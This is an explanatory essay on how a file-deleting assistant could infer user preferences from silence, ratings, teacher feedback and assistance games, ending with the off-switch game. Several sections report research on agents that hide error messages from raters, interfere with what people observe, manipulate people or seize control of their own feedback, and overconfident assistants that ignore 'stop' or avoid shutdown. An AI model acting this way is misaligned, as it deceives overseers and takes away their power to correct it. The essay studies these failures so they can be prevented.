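Repeated silence is easy to overcount. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user sees every deletion and a 50% chance that she never looks. If the assistant applies a ratio of 1.4:1 for each of five deletions she doesn't comment on, E falls to 0.10. The correct figure is 0.25, and further silence can't lower it, because she may not be looking. If she then mentions that she checks the deletion log every Friday, the same five silences put E below 0.01.

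For some people silence means the opposite. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, model a trainer who may reward an action, punish it or do nothing. Write μ⁺ for the chance that she does nothing after an action she considers right, μ⁻ for the same chance after one she considers wrong, and ε for the chance that she misjudges the action. Then

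P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The assistant's user has μ⁺ = 1, μ⁻ = 0.4 and ε = 0. A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. If she misjudges one action in five, her silence favours "wrong" by 0.74 to 0.26, nearly 3:1. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that dog trainers often work like this, giving plenty of treats and little punishment, so that withholding a treat signals a mistake.

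In an online study, people trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions the trainer usually responded to both, and in only six did the trainer mainly punish. Many participants were amateur dog trainers, which probably made rewards more common. Office workers may well behave differently, since few people praise software for each routine task it gets right.

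A program that used this kind of model learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a numerical score. The first program assumed that trainers respond equally often to right and wrong moves, so it learned nothing from silence. In a second study, an improved version also inferred each trainer's habits from situations where explicit feedback had already shown the right move. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the earlier version. The assistant could similarly check how the user reacts to deletions she has already approved or forbidden in her settings.

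*Learning through Discernment* (2026) takes a more cautious approach with a small language model that learns from its users' reactions. Its instructions class silence, moving on without comment, sarcasm and hedging as unclear. This amounts to giving each a likelihood ratio of 1:1, which loses information when a user is known to complain reliably but is safe when nobody knows the user's habits.

Ignoring silence causes a different error when a developer wants an overall figure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deletions were welcome. If users complain about 60% of the unwelcome ones and praise 2% of the welcome ones, the developer receives 60 complaints and 18 compliments, so 77% of the feedback is negative. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulate this kind of problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. The plain average of the feedback was 25 to 43 percentage points from the true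 quality. Starting from prior information about how users respond, a model that estimated who gives feedback on each topic was off by 4 to 13 points.

### Features that nobody looked at

Even an explicit judgement may cover only some of what matters. Suppose being asked before a deletion is worth three points to the user and speed is worth one. She compares the assistant's methods in a hurry, giving speed her full attention and being asked only a tenth of it. Her choices then look like those of someone who values speed at 1 and being asked at 0.3. An assistant that learns these weights will save time by deleting without asking, although on reflection she would prefer to be asked.

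Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study the same problem in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at varying distances, because controlling everything at once is hard. In the paper's model, the demonstrations depend on each feature's importance multiplied by the attention the person gave it. When attention is near zero, the demonstrations look the same whether or not the feature matters. Standard methods assume full attention, so they treat the laptop as unimportant and the robot passes too close to it.

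Neglect can also distort comparisons between options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those where the difference is hidden. Both can produce a 50–50 split, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats both as a small difference in reward. The second case is more dangerous because it includes fluent but subtly misleading answers.

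Xing also shows that the formula can rank options wrongly even when every majority is right. For example, suppose people make 100 comparisons between each pair of methods for old files:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask first against move to a recoverable bin | 55–45 |
| Ask first against delete for good | 55–45 |
| Move to a bin against delete for good | 75–25 |

Asking first wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two options. But the bin's advantage over permanent deletion is easy to see, so the bin has 120 wins in total and asking first has 110. When every pair is compared the same number of times, Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of total wins, so the bin scores highest.

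More labels of the same kind won't fix this ranking. Even for a single pair, the number of labels needed to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who are a third as attentive must supply about nine times as many. Human votes on chatbots contain cycles that no single set of scores can reproduce, as Xing's theory predicts, although differences in taste could also cause them. In a separate set of visual comparisons, the time people took to answer gave information about the size of the difference that the answers alone did not.

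A learner should therefore leave its beliefs about a neglected feature roughly where they were. If a person paid no attention to the feature, her feedback is virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1:1 between any two values of its importance. A learner that sets the importance to zero is treating her inattention as strong evidence that she doesn't care about the feature.

### Asking about the neglected features

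If a difference between two cases never shows up in the feedback, the learner has to ask about it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If some fixed share of tasks is ambiguous, an agent that never asks before acting keeps making mistakes on them, however much feedback it gets afterwards. Asking a few well-chosen questions beforehand reduces the errors quickly.

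*Robots That Know What to Ask* uses the variation between demonstrations to decide what to ask about. People tend to keep a feature steady when they care about it and are attending to it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with the variation in simulations where the demonstrator either pursued or ignored that feature. Wide variation may mean that the person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it, so the robot names the feature and asks the person to demonstrate again with it in mind.

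This gives more work to someone who has already struggled. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show two possible movements and ask which is better. The robot keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features people handled well, assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant hardly matter, and starts afresh on the neglected ones. It is then uncertain mostly about the neglected features, so the questions it expects to be most informative are about those. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

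In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects past people, a stove or a laptop, this starting point produced 13.0% better results than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. The standard method did worse because it started from the misleading conclusions drawn from the demonstrations and had to correct them.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. Both the new starting point and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with explanations. But the researchers told participants what the robot should prioritize and told the robot which feature had been neglected, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds neglected features in real people's teaching. If the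 method wrongly flags a feature as neglected when someone taught it well, it discards good information.

In some simulations, explanations helped at first but later made the results worse, because feedback from someone who looks only at the distance to a person doesn't show how much that distance matters relative to the laptop. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

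### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who pays full attention can still miss what she isn't shown. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers an agent that runs commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log. If the agent hides error messages, she overrates its work, and training on her ratings can teach it to hide them. If she distrusts short logs, training can teach the agent to produce long ones, even though she would rather not read them.

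Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters, watching on video, thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and their approval taught it the wrong behaviour. Given the raters' beliefs, the learner could have treated their approval as evidence that people like grasping.

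Suppose a user reads a report, believes the assistant deleted ten duplicates, and gives it 10 points. After another report, she believes it deleted ten duplicates and one client's draft, and gives it 4. If her ratings add up the value of each deletion, deleting a duplicate is worth +1 and deleting a draft is worth −6. The assistant can work this out even if both reports were wrong about what it deleted, as long as it knows what she believed. If the first report left out a deleted draft, for example, the assistant can then tell that she gave 10 points to work worth only 4.

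But if no report ever makes her believe that a draft is gone, her ratings contain no information about drafts, and any value from −100 to +100 fits them equally well. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can really occur, which never happens if the system always produces reassuring reports.

The proposal is theoretical, and the hard part is knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might approximate those beliefs well enough, since the learner needs only a model flexible enough to represent the rater's beliefs, not the exact beliefs. The assistant can at least store what was on the user's screen when she reacted. If the report turns out to have left out a draft, the assistant can tell from this record that her approval didn't cover it.

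## What a teacher should be able to tell a value learner

So far, people have said whatever came naturally and the assistant has had to interpret it. But its designers also decide what people can tell it. They could provide a yes-or-no button, a confidence slider, or a way to comment on how the assistant reasons. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), which shares its title with Huttegger's work, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that teachers should be able to give a very wide range of feedback.

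### Virtual evidence about anything

Designers usually connect a learner to sensors or labels and let it work out everything else. Demski would let a teacher attach virtual evidence to any proposition, including abstract ones about how to think about a problem. He suspects this kind of feedback may be important for AI safety.

For example, the user's silence after five deletions lowered the probability of E, the claim that she wants to be asked, only to 0.25, because she might not read the deletion log. A teacher now tells the assistant, with a strength of 4:1, that the user does read it. The probability of E falls to 0.12, although the teacher has told the assistant only how to interpret evidence it already had, and nothing about the user's preference.

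Demski also recommends that people exchange likelihoods instead of probabilities. He imagines asking two friends whether an ancient object came from Earth or from aliens. A metallurgist says that her test results are four times as probable if it came from Earth. An anthropologist says that its style is half as probable if it did. If their evidence is independent, the combined ratio is 2:1 in favor of Earth, which turns prior odds of 3:1 into 6:1.

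He doesn't apply this rigidly. The metallurgist knows little about ancient objects in general, so it makes sense to leave her prior out. The anthropologist probably has a good one, and it might be better to adopt the anthropologist's probability and then multiply by the metallurgist's ratio. But we would then lose anything we knew and hadn't told the anthropologist.

When categories are broad, an expert's prior can also affect the likelihoods they report. To say how probable a test result is for "metals from Earth", the metallurgist has to guess which of those metals are common in such objects. Demski would rather ask about each metal separately. Similarly, a colleague who gives a likelihood ratio for "she wants to be asked about files" has to guess which files are involved, so the assistant should ask about client files and old downloads separately.

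### Messages, models and logical uncertainty

Demski presents several objections as an imaginary dialogue between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist", who believes that all rational learning is conditioning. The dogmatist says that every machine has a boundary where data arrives. A camera may be unreliable, but the program can be certain which bits it received. A camera could send likelihood ratios instead, but something inside it would still have to turn light into ratios, so this would only move the boundary into the camera.

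Jeffrey's character accepts this but denies that evidence must therefore concern a special class of "sensory" propositions. That seems right, because the assistant can be certain of the text of a teacher's note whether the note is about a file or about how to reason. But the dogmatist also makes the familiar complaint that a teacher who types in 4:1 has stipulated a ratio with no model behind it, and Demski concedes that Bayes' rule isn't used to choose the ratio.

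A commenter on the essay argued that the learner should condition on the message itself. If a neighbour phones to say she is 99% sure that an alarm went off, a listener with a model of how she speaks can work out the right likelihood ratio, which need not be 99:1. Virtual evidence with that ratio would give the same answer as conditioning on the message.

Demski has two replies. The first concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Suppose the user has given the assistant forty filing rules. The rules determine whether it may delete a certain folder, but the assistant hasn't worked out the answer. An ideal Bayesian reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would already give the answer a probability of 0 or 1. A real assistant can change its mind after thinking for longer, or after a teacher says, "I'm fairly sure rules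 12 and 30 forbid that."

Demski relies here on logical induction, in which probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. The new prices must balance all the traders' bids at once, so there is no earlier event to condition on and no likelihood to look up. He says that this is his real reason for the view and that the examples with telephone calls only illustrate it. The commenter agreed that logical induction is different but still thought the criticism applied to the telephone calls. Conditioning therefore seems the better account of a colleague's email, while Demski's case seems strongest for advice about reasoning. Even for such advice, a teacher has no obvious way to tell whether "rules 12 and 30" should get 4:1 or 40:1.

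His second reply is that the learner's hypotheses may all be false. In the essay, a learner believes that a fair coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and its beliefs swing back and forth forever. The same could happen to the assistant if it assumed that the user chooses "ask me first" either a third or two thirds of the time, when she does so half the time. Each choice would double the odds of one hypothesis against the other. If she chose "ask me first" 55 times out of 100, the ten extra choices would move the assistant from even odds to 1,024:1, making it 99.9% sure of something false. If she chose it 45 times in the next hundred, the assistant would be back at even odds.

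Demski argues that a rational learner should notice such swings and stop trusting them, even before it has a better hypothesis. But virtual evidence doesn't help if the teacher can only favour one of the two wrong hypotheses, so the teacher also has to be able to say "neither".

### Feedback the learner can reinterpret

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour when every source of instruction is fallible. He compares this to a child learning a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, they sometimes misjudge what is correct, and the grammar rules they teach have exceptions. Children learn the language anyway, and some eventually speak it better than their teachers.

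Demski considers Jeffrey's rule, virtual evidence and soft labels as ways to give a value learner uncertain feedback. He calls virtual evidence "one step better" than Jeffrey's rule. Under Jeffrey's rule, a teacher who labels a picture as 90% likely to show a cat has to be confident that 90% is right.

None of these lets the learner revise what the feedback meant. It might discover that a teacher's judgements are worse just before lunch, that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad", or that people who say they don't understand a proposal often mean that they don't endorse it. A fixed 4:1 ratio can't reflect these discoveries. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, also by Demski, proposes reinterpretation as the answer to systematic bias, which a learner can't remove by collecting more feedback from the same source.

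This is another reason for the assistant to store the exact words it receives. A commenter on *Learning Normativity* suggested going further and building in the assumption that the teacher chose her words to be understood. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears the hint "blue" can reason that it probably means "sky" and "sapphire", because a partner who meant "sky" and "water" would have said "weather". Demski liked the idea but worried that the system could never outgrow a built-in model of communication.

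Demski also wants teachers to be able to criticise a way of reasoning, and the learner to generalise from the criticism. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide this generalisation automatically. Suppose the assistant considers four readings of silence equally probable: consent, consent on weekdays only, no information, and objection. If a teacher rules out the first as unsafe, the other three each rise from 25% to 33%, including "consent on weekdays only", which has nearly the same fault. If she instead gives 4:1 evidence against every reading that treats silence as consent, the first two fall to 10% each. But she has to identify the whole faulty group herself, and Demski wants the learner to find it from examples.

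His own design in the essay doesn't allow feedback to be reinterpreted, as he admits, because each correction has a fixed effect from then on. Another commenter doubted that people would be good at this kind of teaching, since they often overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a particular case. That seems a good reason to let the user comment on actual deletions as well as on principles.

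### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, which takes the opposite approach to Demski's open channel. A person and a machine play as partners, and both score points according to the person's reward function, which only she knows. The machine treats everything she does as evidence about that function, including what she says, so it interprets "I'd like you to ask" using the same calculation as for a click.

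That calculation needs a model of how she chooses. The usual one calls her Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of each action is proportional to

e^(β × value of the action to her)

A large β describes someone who nearly always picks the best option, and β = 0 describes someone who picks at random. Suppose the user opens a list of proposed deletions instead of pressing "delete all". If β makes this action four times as probable when E is true as when it is false, the probability of E rises from 0.40 to 0.73. If the designers double β, the ratio becomes 16:1 and the probability rises to 0.91. The ratio now comes from a model, as Demski's critics wanted, but an error in the model can make the assistant overconfident even if no one enters a wrong number.

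The simplest versions also assume the person knows what she wants and can see what is happening. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) keep the Boltzmann model but drop the second assumption, as with the rater who sees only an agent's log.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) finds that when information is limited, an assistant may have reason to interfere with what the person sees. For instance, if she chooses only by immediate outcomes, the assistant can learn about her preferences by hiding some information from her. In that case, the incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers. This result supports Demski's proposal from within the rival approach.

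For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In 2025, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, a system that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. There were more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicted the person's actions and rewards, and the system used those predictions to plan several steps ahead. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. House building is a favourable test because the person has a definite goal and each block she places is a fairly clear clue to it. In 2026, Merker and colleagues studied robots that carry coffee and relaxed a different assumption, that the person attends to everything she cares about.

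### Witness or authority

An assistance game treats what the user says about her values as evidence, though she has better information about them than anyone else. There is a case for treating her as an authority whose word settles the matter. Some preferences don't exist until she makes up her mind, so when she says, "All right, ask me first", she may be making a decision rather than reporting a preference she already had. She also has a right to run her own affairs badly, and she loses it if the assistant can overrule her whenever it has enough contrary evidence.

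The first reason to treat the teacher as a witness is that she makes mistakes. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot that infers a person's preferences can do better than one that follows her literal orders if she is not perfectly rational. It also found that this advantage depends on a good model of her, and suggested that robots should err towards obedience.

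Demski also worries about manipulation in the discussion of *Learning Normativity*. If a teacher's values are by definition whatever she says they are, an assistant could pester her until she says, "Fine, stop asking", and would then count as having satisfied her. A learner needs to be able to treat her statement as a poor guide to what she wants.

Suppose a user sets a rule, "From now on, ask me before you delete anything," and the assistant treats it as 20:1 evidence for E. Three colleagues then independently say they are 80% sure she doesn't want to be asked. Starting from 0.40, the probability of E ends at 0.17, and the assistant might go back to deleting without asking. This is clearly wrong, because her colleagues can't repeal her rule. The assistant should condition on the fact that she made the rule, which it can be certain of, and obey it until she withdraws it. If it doubts that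 she meant to include thousands of temporary files, it should ask her about an exception and keep following the rule unless she grants one.

A guess about her own future is different, because she can't make it true by saying it, and people often mispredict what they will want. Suppose she says, "I'm 80% sure I'll want you to stop asking by spring." If 30% of new users stop wanting confirmations by spring, and those users are twice as likely as the rest to have made such a prediction, the assistant should put the probability at 46%. Here it is conditioning on her message, which it treats as testimony. In spring it should ask her again, because her permission then matters more than her earlier forecast.

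She might also make a rule about her future self, such as "Ignore any change to this setting that I make after midnight." In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), Demski gives reasons why someone might not trust her own later opinions. People forget things, so he wouldn't defer to himself a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday. They also reason badly when drunk or exhausted. The midnight rule deserves the same respect as her other rules, even though following it means overriding what she says at one in the morning. For deletions, the assistant can reasonably follow the earlier rule, since waiting until breakfast does little harm. Following it would be much harder to justify if the late instruction were to stop doing something harmful.

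The colleague's "I'm about 80% sure she would want that" is the easiest case. The colleague is a witness, and her message supports a likelihood ratio, preferably one derived from a model of how she speaks and what she knows. She becomes an authority only if the user delegates the decision to her, for example by writing, "Do whatever Anna says about the archive." Her hedge would then be a reason to ask her for a decision.

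### Certainty and the willingness to ask

A learner that cares only about the user's reward asks her a question when the answer could change what it does for the better. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, makes this precise. Let U be what an action is worth to the user, with doing nothing worth zero. If she knows U and would allow the action only when it is positive, the gain from letting her decide is

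average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

This is never negative. It is zero if the learner is certain of U, because she could then only confirm what it already believes.

Suppose the assistant wants to delete a folder. This is worth 1 point to the user if she no longer needs the folder and −4 if she does, and a question costs her 0.1 points. The assistant starts with a 40% chance that she needs it. A colleague then writes that he is 80% sure she doesn't, which the assistant treats as 4:1, and his mail program sends the message three times:

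| Copies the assistant counts | Probability that she needs the folder | Value of deleting now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

An assistant that counts all three copies deletes the folder without asking. It gives the user's interests as much weight as before, but it is now so overconfident about what she wants that it judges a question not worth the interruption.

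The same error makes the assistant resist correction. Suppose she notices the deletion starting and says "stop", and the assistant thinks she is 19 times as likely to say this if she needs the folder than if she doesn't. If it had counted one message, the probability that she needs the folder would rise from 0.14 to 0.76, and it would stop. If it had counted three, the probability would rise only to 0.17. It would still estimate that carrying on was worth 0.17 points to her, so it would continue. If it had somehow become certain that she didn't need the folder, no number of protests would change its estimate.

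In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey showed in 2018 that errors in a system's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command in this way. Even a correct model may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, published in 2025 by Andrew Garber and colleagues, finds that a machine that knows things the person doesn't will sometimes avoid shutdown when it plays optimally. This can happen even when the person is perfectly rational, because the machine's private information can outweigh her judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that uncertainty alone is not enough. Non-Archimedean utilities can rank one aim so far above another that no amount of the second makes up for losing the first. Designers could use them to rank obeying "stop" above any amount of tidying.

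*Legitimate Deliberation* considers a learner that fully trusts its own future beliefs, including the ones people will train into it. If it expects people to tell it tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today. But Demski thinks such a learner would not be corrigible (safely open to correction) in practice. It treats every future belief as legitimate, however the belief comes about, so it may manipulate people into approving of what it does, or seize control of the feedback and approve of itself. He wants the learner to trust feedback selectively and give no weight to approval it would get in these ways.

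Selective trust is also risky because a learner that can dismiss approval as illegitimate might also dismiss "stop". Demski allows it to resist shutdown when there are "real signs of illegitimacy", and an overconfident assistant could find such signs in any command it disagreed with. It would be safer to require the assistant to stop but let it doubt what "stop" shows about the user's values. The assistant that counted three copies would then halt with the folder half deleted, still 83% sure that the user doesn't need it, and ask her why she said "stop".
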